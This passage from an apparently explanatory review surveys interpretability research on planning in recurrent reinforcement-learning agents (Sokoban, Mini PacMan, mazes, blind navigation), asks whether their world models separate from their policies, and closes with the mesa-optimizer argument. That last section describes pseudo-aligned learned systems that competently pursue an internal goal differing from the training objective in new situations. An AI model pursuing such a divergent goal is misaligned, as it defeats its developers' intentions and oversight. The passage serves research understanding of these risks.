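| ResNet, 9 blocks | Yes | Yes, from layer to layer | Not reported |

DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) both run nine layers of computation per move, like the main network. Bush and colleagues trained each for 100 million steps and the main network for 250 million, so the solve rates are not directly comparable.

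DRC(1,9) solved 84.9 percent of unseen levels. Five thinking steps gave it 45 extra ticks, during which its decoded plan became a more accurate prediction of what it would do, but it solved only 0.8 percent more medium levels. If the researchers used 1,000 levels, as they did for their main network, that is a net gain of eight levels and could be due to chance. A decoded plan can become more accurate without the agent playing much better.

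DRC(9,1) is closer to an ordinary recurrent network because it updates its state only once per move. It solved 94.2 percent of unseen levels and gained 5.3 percent on medium levels when given five thinking steps, so planning of this kind does not require several updates per move. It did take more moves to form a plan. Probes could reliably decode box pushes only in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's path only in layers 8 and 9. Edits to the boxes' routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the plan for the boxes but only layer 6 can change it.

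For DRC(1,1), Taufeeque and colleagues report the box-direction probe's F1 score as 72.3 percent in the text and 60 percent in a figure caption. The probe predicted near-future pushes well but distant ones less well than the main network's probe did. This fits with the network building paths with extension kernels, since one layer and one tick would lengthen a path by only about one square per move.

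### A network without memory

A ResNet has no memory between moves, so it must compute any plan from scratch each time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of all nine blocks of their ResNet, and it reached an F1 score of 84.5 percent for box directions. It also predicted about 80 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Single-layer probes improved over the first four layers but reached at most 63.9 percent, which suggests different layers hold different parts of the plan. As expected, the plan did not improve from one move to the next.

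Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the ResNet has a causal plan representation like the DRC's. Their definition of a causal representation requires edits that change the agent's actions, but they report no such edits for the ResNet.

Bush and colleagues did edit the activations of a different ResNet, with 24 blocks. Their probes for box pushes improved until about layer 10, and their probes for the agent's path improved until about layer 16. Each got worse in later layers. This is consistent with the network planning the boxes' routes first and then working out where the agent must walk. In one of the four examples they show, the early layers send two boxes to the same target, and later layers redirect one of them. In two of the four, the network has a working plan by layer 10.

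Edits to this network worked very well in the first block, although the probes there were less accurate than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a rough plan in the first block and then refines it. Alternatively, the edit may change how the network represents the board. No box ever leaves a wall square, so the probe's vector for "never" may overlap with the features that mark walls. Adding that vector along the short route could make the network treat the route as blocked and take the long one, even if the first block held no plan. The comparison with random vectors does not rule this out.

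The ResNet results show that a network can represent distant future moves without recurrence. Whether recurrence improves the plans is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues report these solve rates during training, in percent:

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8 | 18.6 | 95.4 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 93.1 | 39.7 | 97.9 | 66.6 |
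| 1 billion | 95.4 | 50.0 | 99.2 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 97.9 | 59.4 | 99.3 | 76.6 |

The DRC reached 95.4 percent on unfiltered levels with a tenth of the ResNet's training, and at that score the two networks did about equally well on medium levels. But when both solved 97.9 percent, the DRC was 7 points ahead on medium levels. Sampling error could explain part of this gap, because the unfiltered test has only 1,000 levels. Still, the gap casts some doubt on the earlier finding that networks with equal scores on easy levels do equally well on harder ones.

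### Mini PacMan

In Mini PacMan, the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Eating a power pill makes the ghosts flee and lets the agent eat them for the next 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3), the same architecture as in Sokoban, on randomly generated 13×13 mazes for 250 million steps. Unlike Sokoban, Mini PacMan also changes in ways the agent does not control.

The researchers found little sign of the agent-direction concept from Sokoban, which covers the rest of the episode. After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. Probes that read a single square predicted this well, but predicting the agent's direction required reading the neighbouring squares too. The researchers could not tell whether the network stores only the squares the agent will visit or also stores the directions, spread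 over several positions.

The decoded squares usually formed connected paths, often towards a pill or an edible ghost. The network also seemed to change large parts of its plan more often than in Sokoban, which makes sense because long plans soon go out of date when the ghosts are moving. But the evidence is much weaker than for Sokoban. The researchers tried several concepts before one worked, and they did not edit the activations. Their probes also covered only the agent's own moves, so they do not show whether the network predicts where the ghosts will go.

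### Solving mazes by filling dead ends

A network can also find long routes without generating and comparing alternatives. For example, a recurrent convolutional network, based on a design that Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2022, learned to solve 9×9 mazes from labelled solutions rather than rewards. During training, its output was scored after a random number of iterations, which encouraged it to find the path quickly.

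The mazes have no loops, so exactly one path connects the start and the goal. Plots of the network's output after each iteration, on a 33×33 maze, suggest roughly this algorithm:

1. Mark the start and the goal as positive, and every dead end (an open square with walls on three sides) as negative.
2. Spread each mark along its corridor.
3. At a junction, wait until marks have arrived from all corridors but one.
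4. If all these marks are negative, mark the junction negative. If any is positive, mark it positive. Then continue into the remaining corridor.

Suppose three corridors meet at a junction. If two of them are dead ends, the third cannot lead anywhere through the junction, so the junction is effectively a dead end too. If one corridor contains the start and another is a dead end, the path must go through the junction into the third. There is only one route, so the network can find it by eliminating all the dead ends, without having to choose between routes.

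This method is known as dead-end filling. It resembles the backtracking in the Sokoban network, where negative activation spreads from a wall to the last junction. Dead-end filling would not work in a maze with a loop, because each junction on the loop would keep two unfilled corridors and so would never be filled itself. Many routes work on an open Sokoban board, so the network also needs competition between directions to choose one.

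The maze network therefore shows that spreading activation and better results with more iterations are not enough to establish search. Success on a larger maze also does not show that the algorithm is correct in general. Taufeeque and colleagues cite Knutson and colleagues, who argue that networks of this kind generalise poorly and do not learn correct algorithms. The Sokoban network also failed on large zigzag levels, where the agent must push boxes through a long winding corridor. It solved every size up to 15×15 but no larger ones, even with more thinking steps.

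### A map in the memory of a blind agent

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, studied recurrent agents whose memory is an ordinary LSTM, with no spatial layout in the architecture. The agents navigate 3D copies of real houses without vision. They receive only the coordinates of a goal and their own position and heading relative to the start. They can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. They learn by model-free reinforcement learning, with rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

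The agents reached the goal in 95.1 percent of episodes in houses they had never visited. Their path efficiency, which compares the length of the shortest path with that of the path taken and counts failures as zero, was 62.9 percent. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46 percent, even when the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

The agents almost never succeeded when they had only the current observation, and their performance kept improving until their memory covered about 1,000 steps. They have no touch sensor, but a linear classifier could detect from their memory, with 98 percent accuracy, whether their last action had caused a collision. Accuracy was still 96 percent when the classifier used only 10 of the 3,072 numbers in the memory.

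#### Decoding and reusing the map

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the memory contained a map by training a separate network, the decoder, to draw the house's floor plan within 2.5 metres of the places the agent had visited, using only the agent's final memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area where the predicted and true free space overlapped by the total area that either covered. The average score was 32.5 percent for trained agents and 12.5 percent for a randomly initialised agent moved along the same path. Some of the detail in the drawings comes from patterns the decoder learned about houses in general. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to make a corridor. The comparison with the untrained agent controls for this, because its decoder could learn the same patterns.

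The researchers then tested whether the memory was useful for navigation. After an agent reached its goal, they copied its final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories, and gave it the same start and goal. The second agent scored 85.0 percent for path efficiency, taking shortcuts and skipping the first agent's detours. It did equally well when travelling from the goal back to the start, so the memory was not just a list of moves to repeat.

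The second agent scored about 72 percent when it started with an empty memory, so the contents of the memory account for only about 13 points of the improvement from 62.9 to 85.0 percent that the paper emphasises. The experiment also shows what a second agent can learn to do with the memory, which may differ from how the first agent used it.

#### A map is only part of a model

A map shows which places are free, but not where the agent will be if it moves forward. An agent could predict this by combining a map with knowledge of what its movements do, because moving forward changes its position if the way is clear and leaves it more or less in place if not. Some of the information needed for this prediction differs between houses, and the map contains that part.

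These results are therefore good evidence that the agents remember the layout of a house, but weaker evidence that they predict the results of actions they have not taken. The collision signal comes after the action. To detect a collision, the network must register that a forward move changed its position less than usual, but it does not have to predict the collision.

The Sokoban network receives the whole board as input, so it does not need to store a map, and its rule about pushes is in its weights. The blind agent, by contrast, stores its map in its activations and has to build a new one in every episode.

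### The two-step task

Researchers who look only at behaviour can easily mistake a learned habit for the use of a model. The two-step task, which psychologists and neuroscientists designed to distinguish the two in people and animals, shows how this happens. A person first chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state a in 70 percent of trials and state b in the other 30 percent, while for B the probabilities are reversed. In each state, the person chooses again and may get a reward. The reward probabilities change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

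Suppose a learner currently gives both states a value of 0.5. It chooses A, lands in state b through the rare transition and gets a reward, which raises its value for b to 0.75. A model-based learner then calculates:

$$Q(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$$

$$Q(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

It switches to B, because B is more likely to lead to b. A simple model-free learner instead credits the action it took. It raises its value for A to 0.75 and chooses A again. With the same starting values, and with a missing reward lowering a value to 0.25, the four possible outcomes of choosing A are:

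| Transition and result | Model-based Q(A), Q(B) | Model-based choice | Model-free Q(A), Q(B) | Model-free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, reward | 0.675, 0.575 | A | 0.75, 0.5 | A |
| Rare, reward | 0.575, 0.675 | B | 0.75, 0.5 | A |
| Common, no reward | 0.325, 0.425 | B | 0.25, 0.5 | B |
| Rare, no reward | 0.425, 0.325 | A | 0.25, 0.5 | B |

In 2018, Wang and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on a task in which model-free and model-based learners behave differently only after rare transitions. The network behaved like a model-based learner.

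However, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already described two habits that produce the same pattern. They used a simplified task with no second choice and an 80 percent probability of the common transition. One state gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities occasionally swap. When state a is the better one, choosing A is rewarded in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of trials and choosing B in 32 percent.

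In one habit, the learner treats the result of the last trial as a cue and acquires rules such as "after a reward in b, choose B" through ordinary model-free learning. This rule produces a switch after a rare, rewarded transition, just as a model would, but the learner never calculates where B leads. In the other habit, the learner estimates from recent rewards which state is currently better, then selects the action by a fixed rule. A recurrent network is well suited to this because it can keep the estimate in its hidden state.

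Even the simple model-free learner can look model-based in the simplified task. It usually prefers its chosen action more strongly when that action is correct, and correct choices more often lead to a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. The learner therefore repeats its choice more often after these outcomes, even though it ignores the transition. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a statistical correction removes this effect, but the two more sophisticated habits still look model-based after the correction.

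A learner also gains little reward from acquiring a model in the original task. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, model-based and simple model-free learners both earned a reward in about 56 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports simulations in which planning brought no advantage. In the simplified task, the model-based learner earned a reward in 64.9 percent of trials, compared with 59.4 percent for the simple model-free learner. Akam and colleagues found that the two habits also beat simple model-free learning, so training could reinforce either of them.

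*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a later version of the task that occasionally swaps the common and rare transitions. After a swap, the rule "after a reward in b, choose B" usually leads to the wrong state. The fixed habits therefore stop working, but a recurrent network with enough training might still learn the task by tracking which of the two transition patterns applies and which of the two states is better, then learning a fixed response to each of the four combinations. Such a network would contain information about what its actions do, but might be unable to use it for anything except selecting A or B.

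### What seems to produce planning

Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Results from other networks and tasks reduce the uncertainty somewhat, but few of the comparisons change only one feature at a time.

The ResNets represent future moves without recurrence, but recurrence allows an agent to continue a plan from one move to the next and to benefit from thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they trained their DRC and ResNet on the same levels with the same settings. However, the ResNet has more than twice as many parameters and a different structure.

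A spatial architecture helps in Sokoban. In Guez and colleagues' tests, the flat LSTM solved far fewer levels than DRC(3,3) and did not improve with thinking steps. Those tests measured only performance, not what the LSTM represented. The blind agents show that an LSTM can remember the layout of a house, so some spatial knowledge doesn't require a spatial architecture. Such an architecture may matter more for extending routes square by square.

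Irreversible errors, which are common in Sokoban, are a plausible reason for an agent to look ahead, but none of these studies isolates their effect. A blind agent that takes a wrong turn can usually go back, yet it still learns a map. Mini PacMan differs from Sokoban in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of irreversible errors. A better test would be to train the same network on the same boards but let the agent pull boxes as well as push them, then compare how far ahead probes could predict its moves with and without this change.

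Wijmans and colleagues tested the effect of variety in training environments more directly. They trained a blind agent in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same across episodes. It memorised the shortest paths, reached every goal in that house and failed completely in new ones. An agent that faces a new house in every episode cannot rely on memorised paths and has to learn the layout as it goes. The experiment changed the coordinate system as well as the number of houses, so it does not completely isolate the effect of variety.

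Even in varied environments, an agent may not learn a world model if it has an easier solution. Wijmans and colleagues also examined agents with a depth camera and found no conclusive evidence of a decodable map in the agents' memory. They suspect that the camera allows simpler strategies, so training puts less pressure on the agent to remember where the walls are.

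## Whether the world model can be separated from the policy

The Sokoban network and the blind navigation agents both contain information about their environments, but a world model is separable only if researchers can read it out, edit it or reuse it for another goal without changing the rest of the policy. If they can't, "a model plus a policy" may still be a convenient description, but it doesn't correspond to two separate parts of the network.

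### Four tests

Separability comes in degrees. Most of what people want from a separate model comes down to four questions:

- Does it predict the results of actions that the agent would not take?
- Does it stay accurate when the board changes?
- Can researchers edit it without changing the agent's preferences, or the other way round?
- Can it serve a different goal?

A classical search program passes all four tests. An A* solver for Sokoban has one function for the rules and another that checks whether the level is solved. The rules function returns the result of any push, even a bad one. To make boxes slide two squares instead of one, a programmer changes that function and leaves the goal check alone.

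MuZero is a learned system with a similar division. Its dynamics function takes an internal state and an action and returns the next internal state and a predicted reward. A different function turns an internal state into move probabilities and a value. Researchers therefore know where the model is and can query it for any action. But the model is not independent of the policy. MuZero learns its dynamics function only to predict rewards, values and the moves its search chooses, without having to reproduce the board, and it learns mostly from games it has played itself. The model's predictions may therefore be poor for moves MuZero rarely considers. Because the model also predicts reward, a new goal would require changing it too.

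Nor does a separate module guarantee better play. According to Bush and colleagues, DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

### A definition that covers states but not actions

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition for networks in which nobody designed a model. Let $\alpha$ be the process that turns the world into the network's input, and let $f_1$ be the part of the network that turns this input into some internal activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple readout $g$, such as a linear probe, for which

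$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

Here $\varphi_1$ is a simple description of the world, such as a label a person could assign. Reading the activations gives the same answer as describing the world directly.

This condition is easy to satisfy trivially, so Li and colleagues add others. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple readout from the raw input gives the same answer, and "emergent" if no simple function of the network's output gives it. It is "causal" if it also predicts how changing the activations will change some aspect of the output.

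The plan in the Sokoban network meets these conditions reasonably well. Probes on the raw board do far worse than probes on the cell state. The output is only four or five move probabilities and a value, which is too little to reconstruct fifty moves. Editing the plan changes the route. However, the plan depends on the agent as well as the environment. If two agents play the same board, one may push a box right from a square where the other pushes it down, so the correct labels differ even though the rules are the same. The definition allows this because the "world" can be anything a function can be defined on, including a board together with the agent that plays on it.

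Li and colleagues define what it means to represent the state of the world and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their definition also concerns activations, whereas the Sokoban network encodes its rule about where a push leads in its kernels. The network could therefore meet every condition without having a separable transition model, and it could also have one that the definition does not cover.

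They also accept that a network may combine a world model with heuristics. Their example is a network trained on the board game Othello. The network represents the board internally but still relies on brittle rules of thumb to make predictions. They suggest that a network that only approximately meets their definition has a world model that partly explains its behaviour. That seems a fair description of the Sokoban network, but it leaves open whether anyone could separate the world model from the heuristics.

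### Actions the agent would not take

The probes cannot show whether the world model can be separated from the policy, because their labels record only what the agent went on to do. If the agent pushes a box right from a square, no label records where the box would have landed if pushed down. The label "never" is even less helpful, because it covers both impossible pushes and possible pushes that the agent did not make. A probe trained on such labels can be perfectly accurate without distinguishing the rules of the environment from the agent's policy.

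Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also mention a probe for "possible box directions", which sounds closer to a test of the rules. It reached only about 30 percent accuracy. They do not describe its labels, so the figure is hard to interpret.

The path channels provide better evidence because they also represent routes that the agent never takes. Two directions can be active on one square, and the extension kernels then continue both routes, each from the square where its push would leave the box. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) give these rejected routes as one reason the agent's actual future moves predict the channels' activations only moderately well.

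The network can also continue from positions it would not have chosen. In one nearly empty level, the 2024 team used a probe to steer a box for the first four steps. When they stopped, the network switched from the route they had imposed to a shorter one from the box's new position to the target. When the team later wrote two partial routes into the hidden state, the network extended both.

All of these routes could bring a box to a target, but a full transition model would also predict the result of a useless push, such as one that leaves a box in a corner. The network may compute that result and then reject it, or it may suppress the push as soon as it detects the corner. Researchers could test this by writing arbitrary legal pushes, both good and bad, into the path channels and checking whether activation first appears on the correct landing square.

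### Altered boards

On hand-built levels, the network planned around walls that Bush and colleagues added, but when they removed a wall, it only sometimes took the shorter route. The decoded plans still connected boxes to targets in levels with five or six of each instead of the usual four. On some of the boards without an agent, the network formed a plan and then lost it completely many steps later, which Bush and colleagues call an unexplained curiosity.

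These examples are evidence against the network having memorised boards. They are weaker evidence on whether its world model can be separated from its policy, because adding a wall changes the board but not the rules, and a box still moves one square per push. A network whose model and preferences were inseparably mixed would also adapt if the mixture consisted of local rules applied afresh at every square, which is how a convolutional network works.

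The failures are a little more informative. If a completed route stops a new shortcut from developing, then the knowledge that a box could pass through the gap has no influence once the network has chosen a route. A*, rerun on the new board, would use the gap. The vanishing plans suggest that the network needs the agent on the board to keep a plan, but not to form one. Where the boxes can go does not depend on whether the agent is visible, so if the model were fully separate, the agent's absence should not change the planned box routes.

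### Larger boards and weight steering

Larger boards are a harder test because the network has to apply the same rule for a single push many more times in a row. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on a public collection of levels designed by people, using the small readout that replaces the output head on larger boards.

| Size of level | Number of levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side over 10 squares | 486 | 221 (45%) |
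| One side over 10 | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| Both sides over 10 | 484 | 64 (13%) |

The network never trained on a board larger than 10×10, so solving 64 of the largest levels required it to generalise. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as its training levels.

The low percentages depend on more than how well the model transfers. Many of the levels are hard, since the network also failed more than half of those of familiar size. It solved 14 of the 19 larger levels in one easy set, but none in another set that the researchers also found difficult. The small readout adds errors too, since it agrees with the original head on only about 78 percent of moves. If disagreements occurred independently and each one caused a failure, the network would complete a 30-move solution less than once in a thousand attempts. Most disagreements must therefore be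 harmless, but some of the failures probably come from the readout rather than the plan.

#### Why long routes fail

The zig-zag levels separate size from difficulty, because a person would find their winding corridors tedious but easy. The network always fails on levels larger than 15×15, moving the boxes through some of the lanes without finding the rest of the path.

The reason is that activation fades along a path. Suppose that each extension passes on 0.8 of the activation and nothing else supports the path. After 15 squares, the activation is

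$$0.8^{15} \approx 0.04$$

If the kernel is multiplied by 1.2, each step passes on 0.96 of the activation, and about 0.54 remains after 15 squares. With a factor of 1.4, each step passes on 1.12, so the activation grows until the network's squashing functions limit it. These weights are invented, and the real network extends paths from both ends, but the example shows why a small change can have a large effect and why a larger one can cause problems.

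Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) saw roughly this when they multiplied the hidden-state kernels by 1.2, a method they call weight steering. The network then solved the 40×40 backtracking level and zig-zag levels up to 25×25, but the activation faded again on much larger levels.

The researchers also tried scaling only the kernels of the path channels, which worked less well than scaling a wider set, though they do not report how much less. If the path-channel kernels were a self-contained model, strengthening them alone should have been enough to extend its reach. Perhaps other channels help to keep a plan active, or perhaps stronger extension needs stronger stopping signals to balance it, some of which come from outside the path channels. The researchers' labels may also have missed some of the relevant channels.

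Steering still gives some support to the idea of a separate model. The network's rule about pushes was correct at distances the network had never encountered in training, and only the strength of the signal was wrong. A search program doesn't have this limit, because it applies a rule as exactly the sixteenth time as the first. Li and colleagues call a world model "local" if it explains a network's behaviour only in some situations, and the Sokoban network's model seems to be local to fairly short routes.

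### Editing one without the other

Most of the edits researchers have made change a plan and leave the world model as it was. If they write "right" into a square, the agent pushes the box right, but the kernels still place the result one square to the right.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) came closest to editing preferences alone when they set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero. The network stopped choosing between two equally good routes, but both routes remained. The edit appears to have removed the choice while keeping the world model.

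However, those kernels also contain part of the model. Of the nine weights in each kernel, the researchers say the one for the same square makes the two directions compete, while one for a neighbouring square lets a path turn from one direction to the other. Setting the whole kernel to zero removes both the competition and the turns. The routes may have survived only because each has a single corner, where a straight piece from the box can meet a straight piece from the target without any turn kernel. A more precise experiment would remove only the competition and test the network on ordinary levels with winding routes.

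Pruning is just as hard to edit separately, because the same kernels extend and prune paths. Changing their strength affects both what the network can reach and which paths it prunes.

#### Edits that lead to a deadlock

Many of the box edits that failed in the 2024 experiments would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, which suggests that the policy can override an edit.

This could be evidence of entanglement, because the researchers could not change the plan without the network's avoidance of deadlocks interfering. But it is also consistent with a network that has a separate model. A planner that checks its next move against a model should reject a bad move that someone else has inserted, just as a chess program would reject a blunder added to its list of candidate moves.

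Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) offer a simpler explanation, which is that their single-square edits contradicted the old plan around them and made the network malfunction. If so, the result is little evidence of either a model or an aversion. Researchers could test this explanation by writing a complete and consistent route into the deadlock. If the network followed the route, the earlier resistance probably came from the contradiction. If it still did not, they could look for the activations that stopped it and check whether these depend on where the box would end up or only on how the wall looks.

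### What remains unexplained

Changes that a good planner would ignore, such as moving the agent by one square, can flip the network's plan. An erratic policy could still use a good model, so this does not show that the model is entangled with the network's choices. Comparing the path channels on the original and changed boards would help locate the problem. If the same routes appear on both and only the chosen route changes, the fault is in the selection. If different routes appear from the start, something other than the rules and the board's layout is influencing which consequences the network works out.

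The 21 unlabelled channels also make it hard to separate the world model from the policy. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) call them "not very useful", but suspect that some act as heuristics on difficult levels. Their experiment of wiping the channels' memory cannot determine whether any do, because it would hardly affect a heuristic that reads only the current board.

Even labelled channels often mix different kinds of information. The researchers' informal notes say that in one channel, lines from boxes to targets become active when the agent comes close to the box. Another channel marks some rightward pushes and is strongly negative when the agent has to go down, right and then up. Both belong to the 29 combined-path channels, almost a third of the total. It is hard to say whether such a channel represents what would happen to a box or what the agent should do about it.

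### Serving another goal

In one sense, the network's goal is easy to change. The target locations are part of its input, so an experimenter can give it new places to put the boxes by moving the targets. Bush and colleagues infer from experiments with altered boards that the network searches for feasible routes between boxes and targets wherever they are.

The network has only been trained to move boxes onto targets, and how its paths begin and end depends on that kind of goal. Backward paths start at targets, and stopping signals keep paths from running past them. A new kind of goal, such as lining up all four boxes along one wall, has no single square from which a backward path could start. Forward paths could still grow from the boxes, but the network would have no way to select which ones to keep.

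The blind navigation agents come closer to passing this test. The second agent used the first one's memory to travel from the goal back to the start, a journey the first agent had never made. But the researchers had to train the second agent to use such memories, and its task was still to reach a point in the same house.

Researchers replaced the Sokoban network's output head with a much smaller readout, and the recurrent core still worked, which shows that the plan does not depend on the original head. But they trained the new readout to copy the old head's choices, so the experiment did not test whether the core could be reused for a different goal.

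### A rule and a preference in the same weights

The title of the 2025 paper's earlier version referred to "a transition model and value function", which sounds like two components. The final version describes both as products of the same channels and kernels, so they seem less likely to be separable than the earlier title suggested.

One can still separate the two on paper. In an idealised forward kernel, a push in direction $a$ that is active at one square adds activation to a push in direction $b$ at a displacement $\Delta$:

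$$K_{a \to b}(\Delta) = \begin{cases} m_{ab} & \text{if } \Delta = \Delta_a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The position of the nonzero weight, $\Delta_a$, encodes where the box lands, which is determined by the rules of Sokoban. The weight's size, $m_{ab}$, encodes how strongly the network favours $b$ as the next push. It is larger when $a$ and $b$ are the same direction, because the network tends to turn only when it cannot go straight on. Moving the weight would change the encoded rule, and rescaling it would change the preference.

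The best argument for separability is that the kernels apply the same displacement at every square and on every board, including boards sixteen times the size of the training levels, and even for routes that the network later discards. Because the displacement stays the same while plans, boards and choices change, there is good reason to treat it as a distinct piece of knowledge.

But the weights that make the agent prefer straight routes reflect both how the environment works and how the reward penalises moves. After pushing a box right, the agent stands to its left, and to push it down it must first walk round to the square above. That takes at least two extra moves, which lose 0.2 points. The size of a weight also determines how far a path can reach before it fades, so a researcher who changed it to alter the agent's preference would also change the range of the model.

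The rule is also spread across many kernels. The network has two "box right" channels in each of its three layers, and each channel receives input from its own layer and the one before. That makes 24 connections between "box right" channels, each with a separate kernel for all four gates, or 96 kernels for straight pushes in one direction. Many of these kernels are irregular, and the clean displacement appears only when researchers average them. The other directions have their own sets of kernels, as do the agent's movements. To edit the rule, someone would have to find and change all of these kernels, along with the stopping signals and the signals that erase completed moves.

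On present evidence, researchers can read much of the world model, since they can look at a kernel and see where a push leads. They have not shown that they can edit the model without also changing the policy, and they have barely tested whether it can be reused. The evidence of entanglement with the policy is stronger for how the network uses the rule about pushes than for the rule itself.

### The missing experiment

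Neither Bush and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues report changing the rules or the goal while holding everything else fixed. This would test separability much more directly than evaluating the agent on new boards.

For the rules, researchers could make a rightward push move the box one square right and one square up, a displacement the 3×3 kernels can represent. Banning rightward pushes would be simpler, but a change to the policy alone could produce the same behavior. They would then retrain only the kernels they believe contain the rule, including those for the agent's approach to the box, and freeze the rest of the network. As a control, they would retrain the same number of other weights instead. The model would be editable if retraining the suspected kernels restored good play and the agent still handled pushes in the other three directions as before, but not if play recovered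 only after changes throughout the network.

To test a change of goal, researchers would keep the rules and reward something else, such as gathering the boxes in a block. They would freeze the extension kernels, retrain the rest of the network, and compare it with networks whose extension kernels were shuffled before being frozen. If the network learned much faster with the original kernels than with the shuffled ones, its knowledge of where pushes lead would have helped with a goal it was not trained for.

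The two experiments could have different results. A rule spread over hundreds of kernels might be nearly impossible to edit but still useful for a new goal, because reusing the rule doesn't require changing it.

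## What the findings mean for the mesa-optimizer argument

If a network plans, one can ask what goal it is planning toward. Training selects networks by the reward they collect, so it cannot distinguish between two internal goals that lead to the same behaviour on every training level. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that this could make trained systems dangerous and introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an internal goal. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer.

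### The argument and the definition

The argument has three steps:

1. **Training can produce a system that itself optimizes.** The training algorithm, or base optimizer, searches for weights that earn a high reward. A network that runs its own optimization algorithm may earn a high reward, so the base optimizer may find one.
2. **The system's objective can differ from the training objective.** Programmers choose the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. Nobody chooses the mesa-objective, which is the criterion the network uses to select among its own options. It is whatever criterion happened to work well in training.
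3. **The difference can show in new situations.** After training, the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective. If the two objectives agree only in situations like those in training, the network may competently pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. They call such a system pseudo-aligned.

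"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that meets this definition. The term refers to the whole network, not to a second agent hidden inside it.

The definition concerns what happens inside a system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from a system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though a trivial one.

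Other definitions of optimization rely on behaviour. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described his group's definition as very mechanistic. The group cares about the mechanism because they expect a system that searches to have a coherent goal and to pursue it even in unfamiliar surroundings. In a footnote, they call this a reasonable assumption but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal.

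### Why training might favour learned search

Hubinger and colleagues support the first step with a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options that remain. Suppose an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and the base optimizer can supply $P$ bits in total. It can spend them on tuning the network for each situation, or on building a network that does $x$ bits of optimization by itself, which costs $f(x)$. The best choice is

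$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training has to tune the network for all $N$ situations, so each situation gets only a share of the tuning. When the network itself optimizes, it applies all of that optimization to the situation it currently faces.

For example, let $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, a function chosen only for illustration. With 10 situations, the best $x$ is 5, and each situation gets 1,002.5 bits instead of the 1,000 it would get from tuning alone. With 100 situations, the best $x$ is 50, which raises the bits per situation from 100 to 125. With 200, the base optimizer should put all its bits into learned optimization, which doubles the bits per situation from 50 to 100. Learned search therefore becomes more worthwhile as the environment becomes more varied.

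Sokoban fits this model only loosely. An agent does not need a different policy for each of the 900,000 training levels, since the same corners and corridors recur in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ is vague for this kind of reason.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that some architectures should favour mesa-optimizers. Memory should help because a network can save intermediate results and work on them later. Shared weights should help because they favour compact solutions, and a search procedure is a compact way to encode a complicated policy. The DRC has both features. However, the ResNets represent distant future moves even though they have no memory between moves, so memory is probably less important for planning than this argument suggests.

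A penalty on computing time should have the opposite effect, because it encourages the base optimizer to work out heuristics in advance. The Sokoban reward includes such a penalty, since the agent loses points when it walks in circles to gain time. Late in training, the network's performance without thinking steps improved greatly, while the benefit from thinking steps on medium levels slowly shrank. This would be expected if training gradually replaced search with heuristics, but it could also mean that the network had learned to search faster.

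### The claim about the Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues write in their paper on path channels (ICLR 2026) that their work "answers, in the affirmative, the question of whether or not agentic mesa-optimizers exist". They include the word "agentic" because Oswald and colleagues had argued in 2023 that transformers solve linear regression problems internally and are therefore mesa-optimizers. Solving a regression problem is optimization, but it does not involve acting in an environment.

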